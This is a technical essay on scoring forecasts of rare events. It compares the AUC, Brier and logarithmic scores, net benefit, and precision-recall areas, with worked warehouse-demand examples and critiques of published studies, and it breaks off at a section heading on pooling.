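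$$\text{Brier}=(x-y)^2,\qquad \text{logarithmic}=-y\ln x-(1-y)\ln(1-x).$$

The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores, and users average each over many forecasts.

Both scores reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is $p$ but states $x$. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2=(x-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

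The forecast does not affect the second term, and the first is smallest when $x=p$. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest at $x=p$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat small probabilities differently. If the true chance is 1% and the forecaster states 0.1%, the expected Brier score gets worse by less than 1%, but the expected logarithmic score gets worse by 25%. If the forecaster states 0% and the event happens, the logarithmic score is infinite. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from solar flare forecasting. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a slightly better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite logarithmic score. The economist Reinhard Selten thought it unacceptable to treat a stated probability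 of zero as an "unforgivable sin".

Dimitriadis and colleagues explain the difference by noting that any proper score is a weighted average of the losses of users who act at different probabilities. The Brier score weights these probabilities evenly from 0 to 1, so users who would act at a probability below 10% get only a tenth of the weight. The logarithmic score gives much more weight to probabilities close to 0 and 1. Decisions about rare events are often made at such probabilities, so Selten's objection is weaker for rare events than for a forecast of rain. The H-measure is also an average of this kind, with different weights.

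In the item-day example, the two scores reveal differences that the AUC can't:

| Forecast | AUC | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.50 | 0.0100 | infinite |
| Always 1% | 0.50 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| Model with correct probabilities | 0.92 | 0.0084 | 0.037 |
| Same model, trained on equal numbers of events and non-events | 0.92 | 0.112 | 0.356 |

The last two rows rank the days identically, but training on balanced data inflates the probabilities so much that anyone who takes them literally would do better with a constant forecast of 1%. The Brier score also has a weakness here, because it differs by only 0.0015 between that uninformative forecast and a model with an AUC of 0.92. Readers need to compare the two scores to see the improvement.

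### Whether the AUC rewards honesty

The AUC can't be strictly proper for probabilities, because a forecaster can halve every probability without changing the AUC. Byrne (2016), in *A note on the use of empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, proved that even ranking cases honestly, from most to least likely, isn't always the best strategy.

His counterexample has four cases and three possible results:

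| Cases in which the event happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| First and second | 1/2 |
| Third only | 7/16 |
| Fourth only | 1/16 |

The first two cases each have a 1/2 probability of an event, so an honest forecaster ranks them joint first, followed by the third and then the fourth. The expected AUC is 31/48, or about 0.65. Moving the third case to the top raises the expected AUC to 33/48, or about 0.69, even though an event is less likely in that case than in either of the first two.

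This happens because the AUC divides the number of correctly ranked pairs by the total number of pairs. When the first two events happen, there are four pairs of an event and a non-event, so each counts for a quarter. When only the third happens, there are three pairs, so each counts for a third. The forecaster gains by favouring results in which each pair counts for more. The undivided count, the Mann–Whitney $U$, doesn't have this problem.

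Byrne calls the example "rather contrived". He proves that honest ranking is best if the number of events is known beforehand or if the cases are independent. Demand for different items may not be independent, since one customer's shutdown can cancel many orders at once. But the gain from a dishonest ranking is likely to be small in a large test. In another of his examples, with 100 cases and two rival theories about them, the honest ranking has an expected AUC of 0.496 and the reverse ranking 0.504.

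The AUC is much easier to exploit when forecasts are made one at a time. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, an earlier version of the paper, describes a forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast and always chooses a score above those of all past non-events and below those of all past events. If the first score is 0.5, the next is slightly lower after an event and slightly higher after a non-event. Whatever the outcomes, every event ends up with a higher score than every non-event, so the AUC is 1 without the forecaster needing to know anything about the future. A contest with daily forecasts shouldn't use the AUC over the whole period to decide the winner.

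### Net benefit

The precision formula gives the share of flags that are right. Whether that share is high enough depends on how many false alarms a user would accept for one hit. A user who acts once the probability of an event reaches $p_t$ is indifferent between acting and not acting at $p_t$, so one hit must offset $(1-p_t)/p_t$ false alarms. If $p_t$ is 10%, one hit offsets nine false alarms.

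Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use this exchange rate to define the net benefit of a model:

$$\text{net benefit}=\pi H-(1-\pi)F\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

Never acting has a net benefit of zero. The highest possible value is the base rate, which a perfect model reaches by catching every event without a false alarm, as *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* points out. For a planner who acts at a 10% chance of demand, the item-day example gives:

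| Threshold score | Hits | False alarms | Net benefit per 10,000 item-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 100 | 9,900 | −1,000 |
| 1 | 84 | 1,571 | −90 |
| 2 | 50 | 225 | 25 |
| 2.2 | 42 | 138 | 27 |
| 2.5 | 31 | 61 | 24 |
| 3.3 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For this planner, the midway threshold is worse than never acting, because its 1,571 false alarms cost as much as 175 hits are worth and it produces only 84 hits. The planner's best threshold is about 2.2, where the probability of demand is 10%. The midway threshold is best only for someone willing to act at a probability of 1%, who would accept 99 false alarms for each hit.

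Acting on the forecast has a positive net benefit, and so is better than never acting, exactly when precision is higher than $p_t$. The midway threshold has a precision of 5%, so it helps only users who would act at a probability below 5%.

A model that ranks cases well can still lead to harmful decisions if its probabilities are poorly calibrated. Suppose the same planner used the model trained on balanced data, which also has an AUC of 0.92, and flagged each item-day with a predicted chance of at least 10%. Per 10,000 item-days, the planner would catch 98 orders and raise about 5,340 false alarms, for a net benefit of −495.

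Doctors face the same difficulty when one model ranks patients better and another gives more accurate probabilities. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models of the risk that a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The model with the higher AUC, 0.67 compared with 0.61, was somewhat miscalibrated. Neither the difference in AUC nor the miscalibration is enough to determine which model a doctor should use. A doctor can compare the models using a decision curve, which plots net benefit against the threshold probability, over the range of risks at which patients might reasonably choose a biopsy.

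### A score for events that become ever rarer

Weather forecasters often want to know whether a system remains skilful as they raise the threshold that defines an event, say from 5 mm of rain to 20 mm. Many of their scores, including Peirce's score (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate), fall towards zero as the threshold rises, whatever the system. If the number of warnings stays in proportion to the number of events, the false-alarm rate must approach zero as events become rarer, and in practice the hit rate does too.

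Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, proposed a score that measures how quickly the hit rate falls:

$$\text{EDS}=\frac{2\ln\pi}{\ln(\pi H)}-1.$$

Suppose a forecaster issues as many warnings as there are events. Random warnings then have a hit rate equal to the base rate and a score of 0, while perfect warnings have a hit rate of 1 and a score of 1.

They tested it on 6,266 forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, adjusted to predict heavy rain as often as it occurred. As the rainfall threshold for an event rose, the score settled at about 0.65 for the Met Office's forecasts and about 0.35 for predicting that the last six hours' rain would continue. These values imply that when an event becomes ten times rarer, the Met Office's hit rate falls to about 62% of its previous value and the simple method's to about 33%. The hit rate of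 random warnings would fall to 10%. Peirce's score fell towards zero for all of them, which made the differences hard to see.

The new score uses only hits and misses, so a forecaster can improve it by issuing more warnings. In the item-day example, moving the threshold from 2.5 to the midway threshold raises the score from 0.59 to 0.93, despite adding 1,500 false alarms. Flagging every item-day gives a perfect score of 1. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores false alarms, and advise reporting it together with the ratio of warnings to events. If the planner flags only 100 item-days, to match the number of orders, the model catches 32 of the orders and scores 0.60.

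### The case for a measure of discrimination alone

A defender of the AUC can reply that it is meant to ignore calibration and costs. If a score mixes calibration with discrimination, a developer can't tell from it whether the model needs better information or only a correction to its probabilities. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore recommend showing the ROC curve for discrimination alongside a graph of calibration and a graph of users' losses at different threshold probabilities.

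Some forecasters already follow this approach. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) uses three scores to evaluate forecasts of when the monsoon will begin: the AUC, the Brier score and a score for probabilities spread over several periods.

Each point on the ROC curve, combined with the base rate, gives the precision and, for a chosen threshold probability, the net benefit. A hospital can calculate both from another hospital's curve and its own base rate if scores within each class have the same distribution at the two hospitals.

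This reply works for the curve but not for the area. Models A and B, whose curves cross, both have an AUC of 0.75, but precision on the top 50 item-days is 100% for A and about 2% for B. A reader can't work out either precision from the AUC and the base rate. Reporting the hit rate and false-alarm rate at a few realistic thresholds would be enough.

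## Whether the precision–recall curve is a better choice for rare events

For rare events, many researchers recommend replacing the AUC with the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows precision directly. Critics agree that the two areas measure different things but deny that rarity is a reason to prefer either.

### Precision plotted against hit rate

The precision–recall curve has the hit rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall, along the bottom and precision up the side. Each threshold gives one point. The usual way to calculate the area is average precision: lower the threshold past one event at a time, note the precision each time, and take the mean. If the $i$-th highest-scoring event has rank $r_i$ among all cases, and there are $n_1$ events,

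$$\text{average precision}=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_1}\frac{i}{r_i}.$$

In the ten-forecast example the events rank first, third and sixth, so the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72. Replacing each non-event with ten copies moves the events to ranks 1, 12 and 33. The AUC stays at 0.81, but the average precision falls to 0.42.

Random scores have an area under the precision–recall curve of about the base rate, not 0.5. The cases they flag at any threshold are a random sample, so the expected share of events among them is the base rate, and the curve is roughly a horizontal line at that height. In small tests, the chance of an event landing near the top raises the expected average precision above the base rate. It is 0.45 for a random ordering of ten forecasts with three events, where the base rate is 0.30, but 0.011 for 10,000 item-days with 100 orders, where the base rate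 is 0.01.

For the item-day model, the area depends heavily on how common demand is:

| Base rate | AUC | Precision–recall area | Area for random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.001 |

The model's precision–recall area of 0.27 is 27 times what random scores would get, although it looks poor beside the same model's AUC of 0.92. The lowest possible precision–recall area also depends on how common events are. A model that ranks every event below every non-event gets 0.31 if half the cases are events and 0.005 if 1% are.

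Models A and B, whose ROC curves cross, both have an AUC of 0.75. At the 1% base rate, the areas under their precision–recall curves are 0.52 and 0.02, because only model A puts many orders at the top of its list.

### How the advice arose

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The relationship between Precision-Recall and ROC curves*, wrote that precision–recall curves give "a more informative picture" when one class greatly outnumbers the other. They also showed that if one model's curve lies above another's throughout either chart, it does so in both, because at a given base rate and hit rate, precision depends only on the false-alarm rate and falls as that rate rises. The areas under the two kinds of curve can therefore disagree about which of two models is better only if the ROC curves cross.

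Davis and Goadrich warned against joining the points of a precision–recall curve with straight lines, as people do with ROC curves. The error can be large, as with Model A, which has a precision of 100% at a hit rate of 50% and a precision of 1% once it flags everything. To reach a hit rate of 75% it must flag about 5,000 item-days, so its precision there is 1.5%. A straight line between the two points would put that precision at about 50% and the area under the whole curve at 0.75 instead of 0.52. Average precision avoids most of this problem because it is calculated from the precision at each event, without joining points.

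*When to consult precision-recall curves* (Cook and Ramadas, 2020) reproduces an example from the 2006 paper that resembles models A and B. The first model gives its highest scores to half of the events but ranks some of the others far down. Its AUC is 0.774 and its precision–recall area is 0.491. The second ranks every event within roughly the top quarter of cases but places few at the very top. Its AUC is higher, at 0.873, but its precision–recall area is only 0.036.

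The best-known argument for switching came nine years later. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated several models with 1,000 events and either 1,000 or 10,000 non-events. Two of the models had the same AUC but differed in how many events they ranked near the top. Their score distributions imply these figures:

| | Strong at the top | Weak at the top |
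|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision–recall area, 1,000 non-events | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Precision–recall area, 10,000 non-events | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Precision at a 20% hit rate, 10,000 non-events | 93% | 27% |
| Precision at a 50% hit rate, 10,000 non-events | 44% | 24% |
| Precision at a 90% hit rate, 10,000 non-events | 12% | 17% |

Much of the case for the precision–recall curve concerns how people read charts. The weaker model has a hit rate of 50% at a false-alarm rate of 16%, and this point stays in the same place on the ROC chart whatever the number of non-events. But the model produces 160 false alarms with 1,000 non-events and 1,600 with 10,000. A viewer can easily miss this increase on a ROC chart but not on a chart of precision, which falls as false alarms increase.

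The left-hand corner of the ROC chart also shows the difference between the two models at the top of the list, and the partial area up to a false-alarm rate of 10% separates them too, so detecting the difference doesn't require computing precision.

Saito and Rehmsmeier also re-examined programs that search genomes for microRNA genes, which produce small molecules that regulate other genes. They used two test sets. In the first, 6.9% of cases were real genes and the rest were shuffled versions of them. In the second, 0.8% were known genes and the rest were other candidate sequences from a worm's genome. Three of the five programs scored as follows:

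| Program | AUC, first set | Precision–recall area, first set | AUC, second set | Precision–recall area, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.945 | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.976 | 0.707 | 0.024 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.559 | 0.886 | 0.054 |

On the second set, RNAmicro had the highest AUC, but a biologist with a limited budget for laboratory tests would do better with MiRFinder. At a hit rate of 25%, a quarter of MiRFinder's flags were right, and no other program came close to that precision. This is good evidence that the choice between the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision–recall curve can matter in practice.

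RNAmicro's precision–recall area fell by nine tenths from the first set to the second, although its AUC rose slightly. Real genes were about eight times rarer in the second set, which would have lowered the area a great deal even if the program had ranked cases equally well. For MiRFinder and miPred, both the area and the AUC fell, so those programs did rank cases less accurately in the second set. The precision–recall area alone can't separate the effect of rarer genes from that of worse ranking.

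A later simulation matches the item-day example almost exactly. In *Validating the validation*, Robinson, Glen and Lee (2020) simulated a search for active drug molecules, with 100 active compounds among 10,000 inactive ones. In their first model, scores for both groups follow normal distributions with means two standard deviations apart. In the second, many active compounds score far above all the inactive ones, while others score low. The distributions give AUCs of 0.921 and 0.924 but precision–recall areas of about 0.27 and 0.73. To find half of the active compounds, a chemist would expect to test about 230 inactive ones with the first model and fewer than one with the second.

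Robinson and colleagues recommend reporting the areas under both curves and choosing between them according to the consequences of errors. They add that many "inactive" compounds in chemical databases are only assumed to be inactive, so a model can raise its AUC by recognizing cases from which chemists learn little.

### The case against

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the idea that rare events call for the precision–recall area. Their first theorem writes the two areas in the same form. Let $t$ be the score of a randomly chosen event, $F(t)$ the false-alarm rate with the threshold at $t$, and $R(t)$ the share of all cases that score higher than $t$. Then

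$$\text{AUC}=1-E[F(t)],\qquad \text{precision–recall area}=1-(1-\pi)\,E\!\left[\frac{F(t)}{R(t)}\right].$$

The first equation restates the pair count, since $F(t)$ is the chance that a random non-event scores above the event. The second follows because flagged non-events make up a share $(1-\pi)F(t)$ of all cases. Dividing this by the share of all cases that are flagged gives the proportion of flags that are wrong, and precision is one minus that proportion.

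Both areas therefore average the false-alarm rate over the scores of events, but the precision–recall area first divides it by the share of cases flagged. In the item-day example, a threshold of 1 flags 1,655 item-days and a threshold of 2.5 flags 92, so the precision–recall area would weight the same false-alarm rate 18 times as heavily at 2.5.

The second theorem concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is to swap an event with a non-event immediately above it. The ten-forecast example contains two such errors, one at ranks 2 and 3 and the other at ranks 5 and 6:

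| Ranking | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Ranks 2 and 3 swapped | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Ranks 5 and 6 swapped | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Either swap puts one more of the 21 pairs in the right order, so the AUC rises by 1/21. Average precision rises by 0.11 for the upper swap and 0.03 for the lower one.

McDermott and colleagues state that the higher correction always adds more to the precision–recall area, but this isn't quite true. A swap removes one false alarm at the event's score and also reduces the number of flagged cases there by one, and their proof overlooks the second effect. Moving the $i$-th event up from rank $r$ to rank $r-1$ adds

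$$\frac{1}{n_1}\cdot\frac{i}{r(r-1)}$$

to the average precision, so the gain shrinks with rank but grows with the number of events already found. If eight forecasts have the outcomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, correcting the upper error raises average precision from 0.303 to 0.319, while correcting the lower one raises it to 0.321. Exceptions like this require precision to rise steeply further down the list. In a useful model it normally falls, so the theorem is still a good guide.

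They conclude from these results that the choice between the areas should depend on where in the ranking errors matter, not on whether the classes are unbalanced. That goes a little too far, because rarity does affect how strongly the precision–recall area concentrates on the top of the ranking. If half of the item-days had demand, thresholds of 1 and 2.5 would flag 5,000 and about 1,570 item-days, so the same false-alarm rate would count only about three times as much at the stricter threshold, not 18 times.

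Their third theorem concerns fairness. If a model gives correct probabilities in one group of people and that group's base rate approaches zero, the correction that adds most to the precision–recall area will almost certainly involve only people from the other group. When 0.1% of a group have the event and the probabilities are correct, at most 1% of the group can have a probability of 10% or more, so the group is nearly absent from the top of the list. The proof relies on the second theorem, so it also assumes the usual case, in which corrections higher on the list add more.

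The same effect would arise among items in a warehouse. A supplier who chose models by their precision–recall area over all items would tend to pick models that do well on the items ordered most often. That may suit a supplier who wants the most orders per check, but not one who has promised equally good service on slow-moving spare parts.

### Tests on groups with different base rates

McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size, with base rates of 5% and 1% and an initial AUC of about 0.85. In one experiment, with 200 cases per group, they corrected one adjacent ranking error at a time for 50 steps. To raise the AUC, they chose errors at random, because every correction raises it by the same amount. To raise the area under the precision–recall curve, they chose the error with the highest score each time. Random choice improved both groups about equally, while choosing the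 highest-scored error mostly improved the group with the 5% base rate.

This experiment relies on the second theorem, because its design assumes which correction is best. In the other, more realistic experiment, a program shuffled the scores slightly in several random ways at each of 25 steps and kept the version with the highest overall AUC or precision–recall area. Choosing by AUC raised the AUC within both groups, while choosing by precision–recall area raised it in the 5% group and lowered it in the 1% group. However, each group had only 100 cases, so the 1% group had about one event, and its AUC depended on where that single case ranked. Repeating the experiment on 20 simulated data sets reduces the noise but doesn't show what would happen in a group with many events.

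The results on real data were mixed. They trained models to predict high income, reoffending, passing the bar exam and death in intensive care, and compared groups by sex and by race for each outcome, making eight comparisons. In each comparison, they tested whether models with a higher overall precision–recall area tended to have a wider AUC gap in favour of the group with the higher base rate. They also tested whether this tendency was stronger for overall precision–recall area than for overall AUC.

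There was no consistent pattern when the groups had similar base rates, but the precision–recall area was more strongly associated with the gap when the base rates differed more. Across the eight comparisons, the size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the ratio of the base rates.

None of these outcomes was rare. The lowest base rate in any group was 9.3%, and about 95% of both men and women passed the bar exam. The largest ratio between groups was 2.8, compared with 5 in the simulations. The experiments support the direction of the effect, but they don't establish its size for events with a base rate of 1%.

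### How the advice spread

To find out where the advice came from, McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and the proceedings of several machine-learning conferences. They filtered the papers by keyword, used language models to pick out likely passages, and checked those by hand. They found 424 papers that recommended the precision–recall area over the AUC for unbalanced classes. Of these, 167 cited nothing to support it, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim.

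The 2006 paper by Davis and Goadrich was cited most often, in 144 papers. It recommends looking at the precision–recall curve, but according to McDermott and colleagues it never recommends the area under that curve over the AUC. A reader can use the curve to find the precision at a threshold of interest, whereas the area combines all the thresholds into one number.

Davis and Goadrich showed that a model that dominates in one chart also dominates in the other, which gives no reason to prefer either area. Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2025), in *Why ROC-AUC Alone Is Insufficient for Highly Imbalanced Data*, still credit them with a proof that the precision–recall area is "strictly more informative" when events are rare.

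### Two predictors of corporate fraud

Cook and Ramadas compared the M score and the F score (unrelated to the F1 score), two formulas that use company accounts to estimate the risk of fraud. Their data covered 23,980 company-years from 2006 to 2011. In 103 of these, or 0.43%, the US Securities and Exchange Commission took enforcement action over the accounts.

| | M score | F score | Average of the two | Random scores |
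|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.578 | 0.565 | 0.587 | 0.500 |
| Precision–recall area | 0.0052 | 0.0061 | 0.0065 | 0.0043 |

The M score had the higher AUC, but the F score had the larger area under the precision–recall curve. Cook and Ramadas found that the F score had higher precision within about the top 5,000 companies, and they conclude that it is better for an investigator who wants a high share of fraud among the riskiest companies.

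Their reasoning is sound, but the data hardly support a choice between the two. With 103 events, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.03, more than twice the difference between the AUCs. Both precision–recall areas are also close to the value for random scores. Within each of the six years, the same formula had the larger area under both curves (the F score up to 2008, the M score from 2009). The two areas ranked the formulas differently only when all the years were combined. Averaging the two formulas improved both areas, which is more useful to an investigator than knowing which formula is better.

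Cook and Ramadas also argue that the AUC tends to be inflated when events are rare, but their evidence is the simulation that Richardson and colleagues criticized, in which rarer events are also more extreme.

### Fraud, yeast and ozone

Imani and colleagues tested 20 models on each of three data sets: credit-card fraud (0.17% events), a rare location of proteins in yeast cells (1.35%) and high ozone levels (about 3%). They combined four algorithms with five ways of preparing the training data, four of which added artificial events. They calculated the two areas, the H-measure and two other scores. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between yes-or-no forecasts and outcomes, and the F2 score combines precision and hit rate but gives the hit rate more weight.

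Their most striking example is a logistic regression on the fraud data, before and after the use of ADASYN, a method related to SMOTE:

| | Original training data | With artificial events |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Precision–recall area | 0.708 | 0.711 |
| Hits, out of 148 frauds | 92 | 132 |
| False alarms | 15 | 6,595 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.731 | 0.126 |
| F2 score | 0.658 | 0.090 |

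Neither the AUC nor the precision–recall area reflected the 6,580 extra false alarms in Imani and colleagues' example, though they fault the AUC for this. Both areas missed the false alarms because the ranking had hardly changed. Adding artificial events inflated the model's probabilities, so far more transactions crossed the threshold, and a stricter threshold would remove most of the false alarms. The example is a good reason to check calibration and choose the threshold carefully, but not to prefer one area to the other.

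When SMOTE changed the training data for logistic regression, the area under the precision–recall curve fell only from 0.708 to 0.705. The much larger reported fall, from 0.821 to 0.704, mistakenly starts from the figure for a random forest, a model made of many decision trees.

They then asked how similarly the measures ranked the 20 models, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

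| Data | AUC and Matthews correlation | Precision–recall area and Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Yeast | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Ozone | −0.25 | 0.64 |

They take agreement with the Matthews correlation and the F2 score as a sign that a measure reflects practical costs, but their data contain no costs. The Matthews correlation and the F2 score agree largely because both are calculated from the same yes-or-no forecasts at the same cut-off, and a user with another cut-off might rank the models differently. Nikolopoulos finds that the Matthews correlation, like the F1 score and balanced accuracy, becomes unstable when events are very rare, which makes it a doubtful standard for judging other measures.

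The ozone data offer better support for the precision–recall area. Adding artificial events with SMOTE raised a random forest's precision–recall area from 0.211 to 0.362, although its AUC fell from 0.882 to 0.863. The model had become better at ranking the cases at the top of the list but slightly worse overall, and the AUC alone would not have shown the improvement. But the ozone test data contained only 17 events, and the yeast data only six. With six events, the highest-ranked one can contribute up to 0.17 to the average precision, so differences between the yeast models may be mostly luck.

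A revised version appeared in a journal in 2026 under a stronger title, *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*. In the 2025 version, the researchers had answered Richardson and colleagues' defence of the AUC by recommending several measures together, instead of the precision–recall area alone. Ventura et al. (2026) likewise conclude from work on health-care predictions that the AUC alone is not enough when classes are unbalanced, even after rebalancing. In *The VOROS*, Ratigan and Cowen extend the ROC curve into three dimensions, so that the volume over the resulting surface accounts for both costs and class balance.

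### Users' errors and comparable scores

The dispute mixes two questions. One is whether errors at the top of the ranking matter more to users than errors further down, and the other is whether anyone needs to compare scores between data sets with different base rates. These questions are separate, since the partial area under the ROC curve concentrates on the top of the ranking but doesn't change with the base rate.

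McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision–recall area when false alarms are a serious problem and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as when a laboratory chooses a few molecules for costly tests. They recommend the AUC when misses are a serious problem, when groups must share a scarce resource fairly, or when nobody knows how people will use the model. They argue that in the last case there is no reason to value correcting one error more than another.

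For rare events that last recommendation is weak. Hand and Anagnostopoulos's objection applies here too, since someone who doesn't know how many cases to flag can still be sure that it won't be most of them. People who prefer the precision–recall area because events are rare are therefore often right about which errors matter, even though rarity alone doesn't determine which errors matter. But the precision–recall area also averages over thresholds, giving equal weight to every hit rate from 0 to 100%. A planner who knows roughly how many item-days the staff can check should compare precision at that workload.

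The precision–recall area causes the most trouble in comparisons between data sets. Robinson and colleagues examined 1,310 sets of laboratory tests on drug molecules and found many high precision–recall areas alongside mediocre AUCs, because active compounds were unusually common in many of the sets. In 165 of them, at least 90% of the compounds in some part of the test data were active, so random scores would have had an area of about 0.9 there. Dividing the area by the base rate doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio also changes with the base rate. The item-day model's area is 6.7 times the random value at a base rate of 10% and 27 times at 1%.

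A better solution is to calculate precision at the same reference base rate for every data set, using each one's own hit rates and false-alarm rates. If one warehouse has demand on 10% of item-days and another on 1%, the item-day model has areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.67 and 0.27. Recalculating precision at a base rate of 1% makes both areas 0.27, provided that scores within each class follow the same distributions in the two warehouses.

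## Few events and many series: how the test data shape the area

The area under either curve is an estimate from a limited set of test cases. When events are rare, even a very large test set may contain too few of them for a precise estimate. Forecasters can combine many items or places to get more events, but the AUC may then measure something they didn't intend.

### The standard error

Suppose there are so many non-events that their score distribution is known exactly. We then know exactly what share of non-events score below each event, and the AUC is the average of these shares. With 20 events, it is an average of 20 numbers, however many non-events there are.

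Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error, which Bradley also used, covers any number of events $n_1$ and non-events $n_0$. Writing $A$ for the AUC,

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0}},$$

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that two random events both score higher than the same random non-event, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random event scores higher than two random non-events. For an AUC of 0.85:

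| Events | Non-events | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.054 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 0.054 | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 0.017 | 0.82 to 0.88 |

Collecting ten times as many events cuts the standard error of the area by about two thirds, but collecting a hundred times as many non-events has almost no effect on it. A confidence interval of 0.02 either side of an area of 0.85 would require about 560 events, or 56,000 item-days at a base rate of 1%.

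The expressions for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ assume that scores follow exponential distributions. Bradley says the resulting standard error is slightly too large if the scores are normal, but the excess can be substantial when events are rare. For the 10,000 item-days, with 100 events and an AUC of 0.92, the formula gives a standard error of 0.019, which is conservative compared with the 0.013 implied by the normal distributions in the example.

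*Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses a simpler rule to decide which prediction tasks have enough data. Under this rule, the standard error of the AUC is at most about $1/(2\sqrt N)$, where $N$ is the size of the smaller class. This bound is 0.079 for 40 events and 0.041 for 150. It is loose for good models because it covers the worst case, in which each event scores either above all the non-events or below all of them.

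A simulation in *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers* shows the same loss of precision. Over 100 runs of 1,000 cases each, the average AUC was 0.759 when half the cases were events and 0.755 when 2.5% were, but the standard error of that average rose from 0.001 to 0.005. The standard error for a single run is ten times as large, so an AUC estimated from one such data set with 25 events would have a standard error of about 0.05.

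### Number of events or event rate

In *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025), Minus, Coley and colleagues tested whether the AUC becomes unreliable because events are a small share of cases or because there are few events in total. They started with records of 3.1 million mental health visits, one per patient, and 0.92% of the patients attempted suicide within 90 days. They fitted models to these records and used the models to generate artificial outcomes at rates of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84%. They could then vary the event rate and the sample size, from 5,000 to a million visits, while keeping the real relationships among the 149 predictors.

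For each combination they ran 2,500 simulations with three types of model. They estimated each model's AUC by ten-fold cross-validation, as Bradley did, and compared the estimate with the model's performance on 1.6 million separate cases. The bias in the estimates shrank as the number of events grew and was close to zero at about 1,000 events, whatever the event rate. The usual 95% confidence intervals for the AUC also became reliable at about that number.

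Their results for the hit rate show the pattern clearly. This table gives the width of the 95% interval when a logistic regression flags the riskiest tenth of visits:

| Expected events | Visits | Event rate | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 10,000 | 0.92% | 0.235 |
| 92 | 5,000 | 1.84% | 0.243 |
| 460 | 100,000 | 0.46% | 0.090 |
| 460 | 50,000 | 0.92% | 0.099 |
| 919 | 100,000 | 0.92% | 0.065 |
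| 919 | 50,000 | 1.84% | 0.067 |

Halving the event rate while doubling the number of visits hardly changes the width of the confidence interval. The reliability of precision, accuracy and the Brier score depended on both the number of events and the event rate, although their bias also disappeared with enough events.

The figure of 1,000 events comes from simulations that used the same data to build the model and to estimate its AUC, so it isn't a minimum for every test. If an analyst tests an already fixed model on new, independent cases, the AUC estimate is unbiased even with 20 events, though imprecise. Minus and colleagues didn't vary how strongly the predictors were related to the outcome, and they suggest that fewer events might be enough with stronger predictors.

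A shortage of events can also make the model itself worse. With 5,000 visits and about 23 events, ordinary logistic regression had a true AUC of only 0.53. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, reached 0.82 with the same amount of data.

The study was partly a response to advice against using the AUC for rare events. *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting* (Minus, 2023) describes a 2021 paper in which Adhikari and colleagues advised researchers not to report the AUC as a primary measure. They had found high AUCs alongside very low hit rates at the threshold that maximized accuracy. But accuracy favours very strict thresholds when events are rare, so the low hit rates are a reason to choose another threshold and don't show that the AUC is wrong.

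### Series with no events

A forecaster with many series, such as one for each item in a warehouse, may have plenty of events in total but very few in each series. The AUC is computed from pairs of an event and a non-event, so it is undefined for an item with no orders during the test period or with an order every day.

This happens often with slow items. If an item has a 1% chance of an order each day, independently of other days, a 90-day test has a 40% chance of containing no orders and a 37% chance of containing exactly one. With a single order, the AUC is the share of days without orders that scored lower than the day of that order. Its standard error is about 0.24 if the true AUC is 0.85.

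Minus and colleagues had the same problem in their smallest samples, where some of the ten parts had no events, and they left those parts out. Leaving out items is riskier, because the remaining average covers only items that happened to sell during the test. Many analysts therefore pool the cases from all series and calculate one AUC.

### What pooling measures

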